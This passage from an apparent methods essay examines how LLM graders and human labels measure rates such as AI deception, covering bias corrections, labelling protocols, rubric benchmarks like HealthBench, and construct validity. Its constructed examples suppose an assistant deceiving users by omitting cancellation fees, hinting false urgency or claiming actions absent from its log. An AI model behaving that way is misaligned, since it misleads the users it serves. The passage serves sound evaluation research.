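The uncertainty in a corrected rate comes from two places, the graded test set and the labelled sample. For the Rogan–Gladen estimator, Lee and colleagues give the variance as approximately

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² Sp(1 − Sp)/*m*₀ + *θ*² Se(1 − Se)/*m*₁] / *J*²

where *n* is the number of graded items, *m*₀ is the number of labelled items without the property and *m*₁ is the number with it. Grading more items shrinks the first term. The other two terms shrink only with more human labels, so a team that can grade a million outputs for almost nothing still faces a floor set by its labelling budget.

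For the same grader and a raw rate of 30%, Lee and colleagues say that about 200 labels are needed for an interval narrower than 0.1. Their interval formula gives a width of about 0.13 for 200 labels split evenly between the two classes. Even that width is smaller than it would be at most true rates, because a specificity of 0.7 produces a 30% raw rate from false alarms alone, so the corrected rate is zero and the lower half of the interval is cut off. At a true rate of 50%, the same 200 labels give an interval about 0.18 wide.

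The variance formula divides the bracket by *J*², so a weak grader makes the correction very noisy. At *J* = 0.5 the variance is four times what the bracket alone would give, and at *J* = 0.14 it is about fifty times. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 predict human votes in Chatbot Arena contests between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, and *J* ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. With a tenth of the votes (41 to 49 per contest) as labels, the 90% intervals from Rogan–Gladen were 0.76 to 0.96 wide on average, which covers most of the possible range, and those from PPI++ were 0.27 to 0.30 wide. By the textbook formula, that many votes alone give an interval roughly 0.23 to 0.26 wide, so the graders seem to have added little or no precision.

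A team that has 200 human labels could skip the grader and report the rate in the labels. A condition derived by Lee and colleagues implies that, when the grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal and the true rate is near 50%, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives a better estimate than the labels alone only if both are above about 85%. None of the seven graders they tried on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough for the correction to win, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

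Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, made the same comparison for eight models that graded each other's answers to multiple-choice questions. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult text questions, calibrating the grader took fewer human labels than checking answers directly in 6 of 56 pairings, and the best pairing saved about 31% of the labels. No pairing saved labels on a set of questions with images. These figures favour the grader because they assume unlimited free grading and a labelled sample with the ideal split between right and wrong answers.

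Even though Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, using it would have taken four times as many labels as checking the answers directly. GPT-5.5 got about 81% of the questions right, so a grader that approved every answer would have been almost as accurate, but its *J* would have been zero.

### Comparing two systems

Most benchmarks exist to compare systems, and the correction can make those comparisons worse. Because labels are expensive, a team may measure the grader's sensitivity and specificity on one system's outputs and reuse them for every other system. The corrected difference between two systems is then the raw difference divided by *J* (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1). Suppose two systems deceive users equally often, but the grader's "yes" rate is 3 percentage points higher for one because of its writing style. If *J* is 0.3, the correction increases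 that false difference to 10 points.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe case in the biology questions of MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, according to the answer key. Two larger models graded both:

| Estimated lead of Gemma 3, in points | Mistral Large as grader | Gemma 4 31B as grader |
|---|---|---|
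| Raw grades | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The raw grades put the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction made its false lead almost three times as large with one grader and almost twice as large with the other. Both 95% intervals excluded zero, so a reader would have taken the wrong answer for a firm result. With Mistral Large as the grader, *J* was 0.38 on Qwen's answers, so the correction divided the raw gap of −12.7 points by 0.38 and gave about −33. But *J* was 0.09 on Gemma's answers, so the error rates measured on one model's answers did not apply to the other's. Measuring the error rates separately for each model gave an interval from −64 to +53 points, which was too wide to show which model was better. PPI++ put the right model ahead but overstated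 its lead.

Fiedler recommends that evaluators report *J* for each system, and the difference in *J* between systems, before trusting a correction. In biology this check would have given a clear warning, but passing it is less reassuring. On the mathematics questions, the two models were practically tied and the differences in *J* were small enough to be due to chance. The shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points with one grader and 5.7 with the other, again with intervals that excluded zero.

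The same problem arises when researchers compare one system under two prompts. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six models about cities, films and scientists that do not exist, and used an automatic scorer to detect invented facts. The error in a comparison equals the difference between the scorer's net errors under the two prompts, so an overall accuracy figure can't show whether the comparison is sound. In an audit of 288 responses, the scorer's F1, which combines misses and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect scorer, was 0.916. Its false-alarm rate was 2.6% under one prompt and 33.3% under another, though with 48 responses per prompt, differences between prompts could be due to chance.

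On 300 matched cases, a follow-up expressing confidence in the model's knowledge raised the rate of invented facts by 9.3 points over a neutral follow-up, according to the scorer. According to the reference labels, the increase was 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. For another pair of prompts, Crayton applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to each separately, and the corrected difference had an interval from −15 to +20 points. No comparison in this study changed sign. The reference labels also came from a language model, so comparing them with the scorer's results measures how far two automatic methods disagree but cannot establish which is right.

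### One set of transcripts, two exact corrections

All of these calculations treat the human label as the truth. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that human disagreement is absent or is resolved by a protocol fixed in advance. This assumption is harmless for a multiple-choice question with an answer key, but for deception the protocol has to specify how to label borderline cases, and the corrected rate depends on that choice.

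In the constructed set of 1,000 transcripts, grader A's rate of 16% consists of the 100 clear cases of deception and 60 (30%) of the 200 borderline items. Suppose the team tells its labellers that deception requires a false statement, so they mark every borderline item "no". A then has a sensitivity of 1, because it catches all 100 deceptive transcripts. The 60 borderline items it marked as deceptive count as false positives among the other 900 transcripts, so its specificity is 840/900, or 0.933. The corrected rate is (0.16 + 0.933 − 1) / 0.933, which is 10%.

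Now suppose the labellers are told that a misleading impression is enough, and they mark every borderline item "yes". They label 300 transcripts deceptive, and A flags 160 of these, so its sensitivity is 0.533. It has no false positives, so its specificity is 1. Dividing A's raw rate of 0.16 by 0.533 gives a corrected rate of 30%.

Grader B, which says "yes" to 90% of the borderline items and reports 28%, gives the same two answers:

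| | Borderline items labelled "no" | Borderline items labelled "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Grader A: sensitivity, specificity | 1, 0.933 | 0.533, 1 |
| Grader A: *J* | 0.933 | 0.533 |
| Grader A: corrected rate | 10% | 30% |
| Grader B: sensitivity, specificity | 1, 0.8 | 0.933, 1 |
| Grader B: *J* | 0.8 | 0.933 |
| Grader B: corrected rate | 10% | 30% |

The correction removes the 12-point gap between the graders, which repetition could not do, so a team would reach the same figure with either of them. But the corrected rates now differ by 20 points between the protocols, and both corrections are exact. The misclassification equation holds for any way of dividing the transcripts into "yes" and "no", so as long as *J* isn't zero, the formula returns whatever rate the labellers' division contains. Prediction-powered inference does the same, subtracting 6 points from A's rate under the first protocol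 and adding 14 under the second.

The values of *J* can't show which protocol is right either. Grader A looks better under the first protocol and grader B under the second, so a team that chose the protocol with the higher *J* would only be choosing the one that agrees more with its grader.

A confidence interval around the corrected rate would not reveal the problem. Suppose the team has a very large collection with the same mix of cases, grades all of it with A, and labels 200 transcripts drawn at random. The formula above gives a 95% interval of about 6% to 14% under the first protocol and 23% to 37% under the second. The intervals don't overlap because they account for uncertainty from sampling but not from the choice of protocol. Labelling more transcripts would only narrow each interval.

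Teams often let labellers vote on borderline items instead of writing an explicit rule for them. The voting rule then determines how those items are counted, just as an explicit rule would. Suppose that 40% of a large pool of labellers would call any given borderline transcript deceptive. With the same judgments from the labellers, the rate is 18% if one labeller chosen at random marks each transcript, 10% if the majority of the pool decides, and 30% if the team counts a transcript as deceptive whenever at least a quarter of the pool calls it deceptive.

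Choi and colleagues describe a way to correct for labellers' mistakes. If a team knows the labellers' sensitivity and specificity, and the labellers' errors are independent of the grader's, it can correct the human labels with the same formula and then use them to correct the grader. Without those figures, the team generally cannot determine the true rate from a single label per item. It must get the labellers' error rates from items that someone has already settled, for instance by expert adjudication. This works when a labeller has overlooked a sentence. On the phone-plan transcript, an adjudicator would need to choose a definition of deception before calling either label a mistake, so the extra correction only leaves that choice to the adjudicator.

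Borderline items can also distort a comparison between systems after everyone has agreed on the protocol. Suppose the protocol counts misleading impressions as deception, so the first system's true rate is 30%. A second system tells only 20 outright lies in 1,000 conversations but leaves 330 misleading impressions, for a true rate of 35%. Grader A catches all the lies and 30% of the misleading impressions, for a raw rate of 11.9%. Correcting this with the first system's sensitivity of 0.533 gives 22%, which makes the second system wrongly appear more honest than the first. A graded each kind of transcript the same way for both systems, but its sensitivity fell because nearly all of the second system's deceptions were misleading impressions, most of which A misses. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate error rates for different groups of items, such as long and short responses. Here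 the groups would have to be clear and borderline cases, and the labellers would need to record which group each item belongs to.

### A stated protocol as the target

Defenders of the view can accept these calculations and still deny that they count against it. Doctors may disagree about which cut-off should define high blood pressure, but the share of adults above a stated cut-off is a matter of fact. Similarly, a team can publish its labelling instructions, its voting rule and a description of its labellers, and then estimate the rate under that protocol. Another team can repeat the exercise with a different grader and should get the same answer within the margin of error, which it could not expect from raw grades.

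This reply is sound, and for some properties it is complete. A win rate on Chatbot Arena is meant to measure how often users prefer one model's answers, so the users' votes define the correct result. Something similar may be true of helpfulness, if the benchmark's purpose is to predict what people will find helpful. Lee and colleagues add that where people systematically disagree, the target may have to be a distribution over human judgments. The team could then report that nearly everyone considers 10% of the transcripts deceptive and that another 20% divide the labellers, with 40% calling them deceptive and 60% disagreeing. Those figures contain more information than a single rate of 10%, 18% or 30%.

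According to this reply, a corrected rate estimates the share of outputs that these labellers, following this protocol, would have marked "yes" if they had labelled everything. The estimate is good if *J* is well above zero and if the labelled sample is representative or at least has the same grader error rates as the full set. It applies only to the grader version and prompt that the team calibrated. A reader who sees "10% of conversations were deceptive" needs to know that the labellers required a false statement, because an equally careful team using the same transcripts and grader could have reported 30% under a broader definition.

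The argument for correcting the rate with human labels is weaker for deception than for preferences, because labellers can be deceived too. Suppose an answer about the price of a phone plan is polite and accurate but omits the cancellation fee. A labeller who doesn't know about the fee will label the answer as not deceptive. If the grader also misses the omission, the two labels agree, and the item counts as evidence of the grader's specificity. If the grader knows about the fee and labels the answer as deceptive, that counts as a false positive, and the correction lowers the rate to match what the labellers noticed.

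## The view that the rubric defines the property

On the third view, an item has the property if it satisfies the rubric's written criteria, and the rate is the share of items that do. The standard is the rubric rather than human labels, so an oversight by labellers, such as missing a cancellation fee, doesn't change the rate. Repeated grading can still remove a grader's slips, and human labels can show where the grader misapplied a criterion. But if the criteria are precise, there is no further "real" rate of deception for the grades to converge to, because "deception" has no other meaning in the benchmark.

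### Bridgman's operationalism

The view descends from operationalism, which the American physicist Percy Bridgman set out in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927). Bridgman worked with pressures so high that every known gauge broke, so he had to keep inventing ways to measure them. He concluded that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". His main example was length, since people measure a table with a ruler but find the distance to the moon by timing light. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) explains, Bridgman thought that different operations strictly give different concepts, which should have different names. He allowed scientists to keep a single name, as a practical convenience, if the methods gave the same numbers wherever both applied.

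On this view, the operation that defines a benchmark's property is applying its rubric. Two benchmarks with different deception rubrics therefore measure different properties, so rates of 10% on one and 30% on the other do not contradict each other. This removes the difficulty with applying the correction formulas to the 1,000 transcripts, where two labelling protocols gave two exact answers.

### How HealthBench scores a reply

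HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, comes close to putting this view into practice. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and the system under test must write the next reply in each. A group of 262 physicians wrote the criteria for judging replies, typically about eleven per conversation, and gave each criterion between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for things a good reply avoids. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 decides whether the reply meets each criterion, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible. If a rubric has criteria worth 8, 5 and −6 points, a reply that meets the first and the last earns 2 of 13 points, or 15%.

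OpenAI also had physicians check whether replies met 34 of the more general criteria, which produced 60,896 judgments that Borgohain and Mariathas re-analysed in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026). OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with the physicians' and found an average F1 of 0.709 across "met" and "not met". The physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against each other, depending on the theme of the conversation. *PRBench* (2025), another benchmark with criteria written by experts, also found that its better graders agreed with experts about as well as experts agreed with each other.

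A defender of the view can conclude that the model applies the rubric about as well as a doctor does. However, the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases after reading the same criterion and the same reply, so the text often does not determine the verdict. Rewriting a few bad criteria would not solve this, because differences between criteria explained only 4% to 7% of the variation in disagreement.

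One of Borgohain and Mariathas's results is more encouraging for the view. Physicians disagreed on 13.4% of the cases where the medical facts themselves were uncertain and 13.2% of those where nothing was uncertain, so people can evidently agree on whether a reply meets a criterion even when the medicine is unsettled. Disagreement rose to 28.0% when the conversation was ambiguous or lacked necessary information, and benchmark designers can fix those problems. But these categories explained only about 3% of the variation, so most of the disagreement would probably remain after such fixes.

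### Splitting deception into criteria

The question "Was the assistant deceptive?" leaves each grader to decide how misleading a reply has to be. For the constructed set of transcripts, a team could replace it with three narrower criteria:

- The assistant makes a statement that contradicts the documents available to it.
- The assistant answers a question about a product's price and leaves out a cost that appears in those documents.
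- The assistant claims to have done something that does not appear in its activity log.

A transcript counts as deceptive if it meets any of these criteria. Suppose 290 of the 1,000 transcripts do, and graders A and B can both check the documents and the log accurately. Both will report 29%, instead of the 16% and 28% they reported when each used its own idea of deception.

Experiments support the claim that splitting helps. *RubricsTree* (2026) compared a structured rubric for health assistants with the judgments of six medical experts. Chance-corrected agreement with the experts was 0.79 for the structured rubric and 0.43 for a baseline that used general principles.

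Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, studied why specific criteria help. They had three models grade 490 pairs of medical answers, each with one correct answer and one containing a convincing falsehood. With a single generic rubric, the models differed widely in how often they scored the correct answer higher, but the gap narrowed when each question had its own detailed criteria. Removing the criteria that checked specific facts raised the share of tied scores on the hardest pairs from 3.6% to 39%. A detailed rubric therefore seems to work mainly by specifying which facts the grader should look for. However, the test favoured the detailed rubrics because the program that generated them had information about the correct answers.

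Yes/no criteria may also be easier to apply than graded ones. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) found that dropping the "partly met" option raised agreement between models and people by about 20 percentage points. Much of this gain could be due to chance, since even random guesses agree more often with two options than with three.

Repeated grading may add little when the criteria are detailed. *ProfBench* (2025), which covers professional tasks, found that GPT-4.1's agreement with human labels varied by no more than 0.2% across three runs, and so ran each grader only once.

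### Terms that the grader has to interpret

Narrower criteria contain vague terms of their own. On the phone-plan transcript, a grader using the second criterion has to decide whether a fee charged only to customers who leave early is a cost of the product. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the term "ambiguity collapse" for a model's tendency to settle on one reading of such terms. They give the example of OpenAI's rubric for political bias in ChatGPT, which is detailed but relies on terms such as "legitimate viewpoints" and "appropriate coverage". People from different political traditions understand these terms differently, so the grader has to choose a reading.

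Gur-Arieh and colleagues name several risks of leaving these decisions to a model. One is the displacement of interpretive authority, in which the company that trained the grader ends up deciding what counts as deception, although nobody chose it for that role. Another is deliberative closure, in which the team never argues about the phone-plan transcript and so never discovers that its rubric needs another sentence. In "normative smuggling", the model's value judgment appears in the results as if it followed from the rubric. In the "loss of residuals", the grader records a borderline case as an ordinary "yes" or "no", and readers can't tell that it was borderline.

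Other risks arise when many people use the labels. Later researchers may treat them as ground truth, which the paper calls interpretive lock-in. If most models apply the same reading, a "monoculture" develops, and their agreement can look like proof that the reading is correct.

The paper argues from examples and does not measure how often graders make such choices, but *Autorubric* (2026) gives some idea. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash applied the same 931 criteria to research reports from three systems and gave the same verdict 78.5% of the time. Some of their disagreements must be plain mistakes rather than differences in interpretation. Chance-corrected agreement was highest for the weakest system (0.65) and lowest for the strongest (0.40), so the choice of grader may matter most when a benchmark compares good systems.

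An operationalist can respond by making the grader part of the operation. Bridgman wanted to specify every detail of a measurement. For measuring a moving street car, he asked whether we should jump on from behind with the meter stick or let the car pick us up in front. Similarly, a team could define deception as whatever a particular version of GPT-4.1 marks as deceptive with a given rubric, prompt and temperature. Repeated grading would then converge to the correct rate by definition, because the grader's expected score would be the property.

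If the rubric and a particular model's grading together define the property, the grader can no longer make a systematic mistake. If it overlooks a lie near the end of a long transcript on every run, the transcript counts as not deceptive. Once the provider withdraws that version of the model, nobody can measure the property again. If the team instead defines the property by the rubric's text alone, the grader can be wrong, but the text won't settle whether some transcripts are deceptive.

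Teams can leave fewer cases undecided by revising the rubric. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a content-moderation process in which a model applies several paraphrases of the same policy. When the verdicts conflict, the case goes back to the people who write the policy. This process uses the grader's inconsistency to find undecided cases, but it misses those where the model adopts the same questionable reading under every paraphrase.

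### Graders that depart from the rubric

A clear rubric defines the reported rate only if the grader follows it. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests. For each request, a grader compared a system's answer with a baseline answer on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict on a five-point scale.

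If the overall verdict rests on the five criteria, the scores for those criteria should predict it. Feuer and colleagues fitted the formula

overall verdict = *b*₀ + *b*₁*f*₁ + … + *b*₅*f*₅ + error

where *f*₁ to *f*₅ are the criterion scores and the *b* values are weights estimated from the data. A second version added squares and products of the scores, in case the grader combined them in a more complicated way. "Schematic adherence" is the share of the variance in overall verdicts that the better formula explains. The remainder varied greatly between graders:

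| Grader | Variance in the overall verdict left unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

These figures probably overstate how far the graders departed from their instructions. The prompt told them to decide how much each criterion mattered for the task, while the formula used the same weights for every task. A grader that gave correctness more weight on mathematics questions and style more weight on poems would follow the prompt but still leave variance unexplained. Missing scores may also have added to the unexplained variance. When the software couldn't find a score in the grader's output, it recorded a tie, which happened for 8% to 40% of DeepSeek's scores, depending on the set-up,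 but almost never for GPT-4o-mini's. Even so, a reader who knew DeepSeek's five scores could hardly have predicted its verdict. All four graders are old by current standards, and the study covers only one benchmark.

High schematic adherence does not prove that a grader followed the rubric, either. A grader could pick a winner on general impression and then favor it on every criterion, and the five scores would predict its verdict perfectly. To detect this, Feuer and colleagues also measured discriminant validity, the extent to which scores for different criteria measure different things. One of their measures compares the correlation between scores on different criteria with the correlation between scores on the same criterion across questions. If the two are about equal, the scores for different criteria are measuring the same thing.

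The rank correlation was above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria. Some of this correlation may be real, since a system that writes more correct answers probably writes more complete ones too. Conciseness was easier to tell apart from the other criteria, but it had little influence on the overall verdicts. A reader who took the rubric as the definition of a good answer would therefore be wrong about what the benchmark rewarded.

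HealthBench avoids part of this problem because the grader judges only the individual criteria, and a fixed formula combines those judgments. The grader can still apply a criterion differently from the person who wrote it. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) found that three language models were consistently stricter than human experts about whether an output met a criterion, probably because the models treated partial fulfilment differently.

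### What the criteria leave out and bring in

The rubric may fit the named property badly even if every grader follows it perfectly. In the constructed example, the 290 transcripts that meet the criteria include all 100 outright lies, 150 of the 200 borderline items, and 40 of the 700 transcripts with nothing suspicious in them. Those 40 technically meet the second criterion because the assistant didn't repeat a cancellation fee that the user had already mentioned. The other 50 borderline items don't meet any criterion. In one of them, the assistant lists every cost but falsely hints that an offer is about to end.

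The rubric's rate of 29% is close to the 30% found by counting every misleading impression as deception, but only because the rubric's errors nearly cancel. Under that definition, it mislabels 90 transcripts. If the company then trains the assistant to mention every cost, all 190 transcripts that met only the second criterion stop meeting it, and the rubric's rate falls to 10%. But if the assistant now misleads users with false urgency instead in the 150 borderline cases, the rate of misleading conversations is still 30%.

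Farrow and colleagues measured how much real medical rubrics leave out. They took replies by OpenAI's o3 model to questions from three medical benchmarks and had another model insert one error into each, such as a wrong dose or an invented study. Then they scored the original and altered replies with each benchmark's own rubric and grader. On all three benchmarks, the two versions most often tied. In one example, multiplying a dose by a hundred left the score almost unchanged.

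They summarised the results as the share of comparisons in which the original scored higher, counting ties as half. Chance would give 0.5 and a perfect rubric would give 1. HealthBench reached 0.599. HealthBench Professional, a newer version for questions from clinicians, was close to chance, perhaps because the questions tested had only about two criteria each.

Twelve clinicians and medical students reviewed 117 of the altered HealthBench replies and judged in 80% of their reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. Reviewers agreed strongly that wrong doses could, yet the rubrics were especially poor at detecting them. The errors were artificial, so the study can't show how often such errors go unnoticed in ordinary replies. It does show that repeated grading would not help, because if no criterion mentions the dose, a grader that marks every criterion correctly will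 give the original and altered replies the same score every time. Ties remained the most common result when Farrow and colleagues tried two other graders on HealthBench.

Adding criteria for known types of error improved detection. A criterion for invented evidence caught 90.6% of the invented studies, but it also flagged many real ones, especially those published after the grader's training data ended. The criterion thus penalised replies for citing recent research, which has nothing to do with honesty. Length can similarly affect a score, because a longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion. *InclusionMed* (2026) notes that HealthBench Professional adjusts its scores for length.

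### Naming the rate after the rubric

An operationalist can accept all of this and rename the measured property. The team would report that 29% of conversations met at least one criterion of its Product Disclosure Rubric, version 1, instead of reporting that 29% were deceptive. No transcript would then have the wrong label, because the team would no longer claim to measure deception. This follows Bridgman's advice to use a separate name for each set of operations.

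The narrower claim is enough for some readers. For example, a regulator who requires sellers to disclose cancellation fees wants to know how often the assistant leaves them out, however deception is defined. The rubric rate measures this directly, and a second team can check it.

Someone deciding whether to let the assistant advise elderly customers wants to know how often it will mislead people, including in ways that the rubric's writers did not foresee. The renamed rate measures three kinds of behaviour, and the person deciding must still work out how much those have to do with misleading people. The rate also can't be combined with one from another rubric without evidence that the two rubrics agree on the same transcripts. The philosopher Carl Hempel made a similar objection to Bridgman in 1966. He argued that if every method of measurement creates its own concept, science ends up with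 endless concepts of length and temperature and no simple account that connects them.

Renaming the rate also removes the grounds for criticising the rubric. The philosopher Donald Gillies pointed out that if a method of measurement completely defines a concept, the method is automatically valid. A team that found the 50 transcripts with false urgency could write a new rubric, but the new rubric would measure a different property, so the team couldn't call it a better measure of deception.

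In practice, rubric writers start with some idea of what deception is, which is why they include a criterion about hidden costs, leave out one about spelling, and add criteria when they find a deceptive transcript that the rubric missed. Bridgman himself conceded in 1938 that equating meanings with operations was "obviously going too far when taken out of context". Later psychologists kept operational definitions as provisional tools, which they could revise as they learned more about what they were trying to measure.

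## The view that the property must be defined and validated first

On the fourth view, a team must write down the idea of deception its rubric is based on before it grades anything, and then gather evidence that the grades follow that idea. Until it has done both, the 16% figure describes how a grader behaves and has no established connection with deception. Psychologists and political scientists worked out the reasons long before language models existed, mostly in debates about intelligence tests, personality tests and indexes of democracy.

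### True scores and property scores

The argument starts from the true score, the average score a person would get over endless repetitions of a test. Textbooks often describe it as the thing the test is meant to measure. Borsboom (2003), in *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, calls this a serious mistake and invents an absurd test to show why. The test asks people whether they would like to be a military leader, gives them a simple arithmetic problem, and asks whether they are over six feet tall. The examiner adds up the answers and multiplies the total by the number of letters in the person's name. The scores don't measure anything of interest, even though everyone has a true score on the test and the test would probably be highly reliable, since names and heights stay the same.

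His second example is a diagnostic test for Alzheimer's disease that goes wrong only through random equipment failures. It gives the right answer for 80% of patients who have the disease and 70% of those who don't. If having the disease is scored as 1 and not having it as 0, a sick patient's true score is 0.8 instead of 1, and a healthy patient's is 0.3 instead of 0. If 10% of the patients are sick, the average true score is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.35, so endless repetition converges to a rate of 35%. The random errors can't cancel because a yes/no answer for a sick patient can only be wrong in one direction. A majority vote would avoid this bias, as in the cancellation-fee example.

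Borsboom also describes when the two scores coincide. Astronomers who measure a planet's position many times have a valid instrument, a fixed target, a continuous scale, and errors that come from many small independent disturbances, so the average of their readings is a good estimate of the position. He says that no psychological tests meet these conditions.

One of Borsboom's objections does not apply to language models. People who sit the same test again remember their answers, learn or get tired, so Lord and Novick had to imagine brainwashing a "Mr. Brown" between repetitions. Borsboom concludes that the true score is best regarded as a fiction. A language-model grader can start each run with no memory of the previous one, so a team can actually carry out these repetitions. The grader's expected score is therefore real, but it is specific to one test and may not match the property being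 graded.

The same confusion can affect a common correction for random error. Such error weakens the correlation between two sets of scores, so researchers can divide the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If a grader's scores correlate at 0.50 with human scores, and the reliabilities are 0.64 and 0.81, the corrected figure is 0.50 / 0.72, or about 0.69. Borsboom and Mellenbergh argued in *True scores, latent variables, and constructs* (2002) that such corrected figures are not correlations between the underlying properties. In this example, 0.69 is an estimate of the correlation between the grader's long-run average scores and the long-run average human scores, whatever either set measures.

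### Evidence when no criterion is good enough

If everyone accepts some set of labels as the standard, a team can validate a grader by comparing it with those labels. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) addresses cases where no available standard is fully adequate. In one example, a psychologist checks whether a drawing test detects compulsive rigidity by comparing its results with a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist has rated an easy-going patient as rigid, partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Straightening a blotter may be no better a sign of rigidity than the drawing test, so a disagreement between the test and the psychiatrist does not show which is wrong.

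Cronbach and Meehl proposed testing a whole set of predictions. A theory of anxiety, for example, makes claims about how anxious people behave and which other traits they have. They called such a system of laws a nomological network. They imagined a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The test could be measuring anxiety or academic ambition. In their example, further studies find that the scores also correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness (0.45) and with poor thinking after painful electric shocks (0.55), but hardly at all with social class or career aims. These results suggest that the test measures anxiety rather than ambition.

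For deception, a team might predict that users hold more false beliefs after conversations that the grader marked as deceptive. It might also predict that the measured rate of deception rises when the assistant is told to sell as much as possible, and that this rate doesn't depend on how polite the replies are. If the rate varied with politeness, the team would have found a fault in the measurement without needing labels known to be correct.

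Cronbach and Meehl wanted researchers to estimate how much of the variation in a test's scores comes from the property, rather than simply pass or fail the test, and they showed how to set limits on that share. If creativity has nothing to do with knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 0.40², or 16%, of the reliable variation is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires creativity, a tentative lower limit for the relevant share is 0.60², or 36%, which puts the share between 36% and 84%. The same calculation would work for a deception grader whose scores correlate with transcript length.

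Construct validation requires researchers to share a theory of the property. Cronbach and Meehl describe two researchers who define "aggressiveness" differently. The first means open assault, and the second also includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second researcher that a test measures aggressiveness convinces the first that it does not. People who disagree about whether omissions are deceptive would have the same trouble agreeing on whether a test measures deception.

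A network of correlations also doesn't determine the rate. Adding 12 points to every system's score changes no correlation, and in the essay-marking audit two graders had the same correlation with human marks although their averages differed by 149 points. Graders A and B from the constructed example would probably both pass the tests suggested above, since both catch every outright lie and clear every innocent transcript, but one would report 16% and the other 28%. This may be acceptable for a benchmark that only ranks systems, but one that publishes a rate also has to validate the point at which a "no" becomes a "yes".

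Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that psychologists often use the term "construct validity" but seldom follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

### Whether the property exists

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The concept of validity*, proposed a much simpler account, in which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the test's results. A bathroom scale is valid because people have weight and their weight moves the needle. A grader that marks every transcript longer than 500 words as deceptive is not a valid measure of deception, even if its answers correlate strongly with deception, because transcript length determines those answers.

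Borsboom had objected in his dissertation that networks in psychology are too loose to identify anything. If intelligence is whatever goes with more general knowledge and less criminal behaviour, many other traits fit the description. The predictions about deception have the same weakness, since carelessness could also fit them. An assistant that carelessly misstates prices also leaves users with false beliefs, and pressure to sell might make it more careless.

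On this account, validity has no degrees, which contradicts Cronbach and Meehl as well as Jacobs and Wallach. The disagreement is partly about what "validity" means, because Borsboom separates whether a test measures the right attribute from how well it does so. The example grader from the correction formula, which gave a rate of 36% when the true rate was 10%, could still be valid in his sense. Validity in this sense is necessary for a correct rate but far from sufficient.

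The condition that the attribute must exist is harder to apply to deception than to weight. Some transcripts contain false statements and some create misleading impressions, and either feature could cause a grader to say "yes". Deception could also mean an intention to mislead, which would be a fact about the assistant, and the transcript is only evidence of it. Borsboom thinks definitions often result from research, so he doesn't require a finished one at the start. But he does require the word to refer to something, and "deception" may refer to several things at once.

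### From the word "deception" to a rate

Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, divide the route from a concept to a number into four levels. They were writing for political scientists, who have similar trouble with "democracy", but the levels fit a benchmark well:

| Level | What it contains | In a deception benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | The range of meanings people attach to the word | Lying, misleading by omission, false urgency, insincere praise |
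| Systematized concept | The specific meaning that the researchers adopt | For example, "leaves a reasonable user with a false belief about the cost" |
| Indicators | The procedure for producing scores | The rubric, the grader's version and prompt, and the rule for combining grades |
| Scores | The results for the cases | A label for each of the 1,000 transcripts, and the rate of 16% |

Researchers move down the table by choosing a meaning, turning it into a procedure, and applying the procedure to the cases. Repeated grading redoes only the last step, so it can make the scores steadier but cannot change the levels above them. Rewording the rubric or replacing the grader changes the procedure, which is the third level.

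A property is ill-defined at the first two levels. At the first, the word has several meanings, which is normal and harmless by itself. Problems arise when a team skips the second level and leaves the meaning up to each grader.

Adcock and Collier use "validity" only for the relation between the scores and the systematized concept, and treat disputes about the background concept as a separate matter. In their example, a critic doubts that Mexico deserved 5 out of 10 for democracy before 2000, when one party had long held power. The critic may mean that the index misapplies its own definition, which is a complaint about measurement, or that the definition leaves out something important about democracy, which is a dispute about the background concept.

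Critics of grader A's 16% can make the same two complaints. If the team's definition requires a false statement, the correct rate is 10%, and the 60 borderline transcripts that A counts are measurement errors that better grading would remove. A critic who thinks that hiding a cancellation fee is deceptive will reject the 10% too, because they object to the definition, which better grading would not change.

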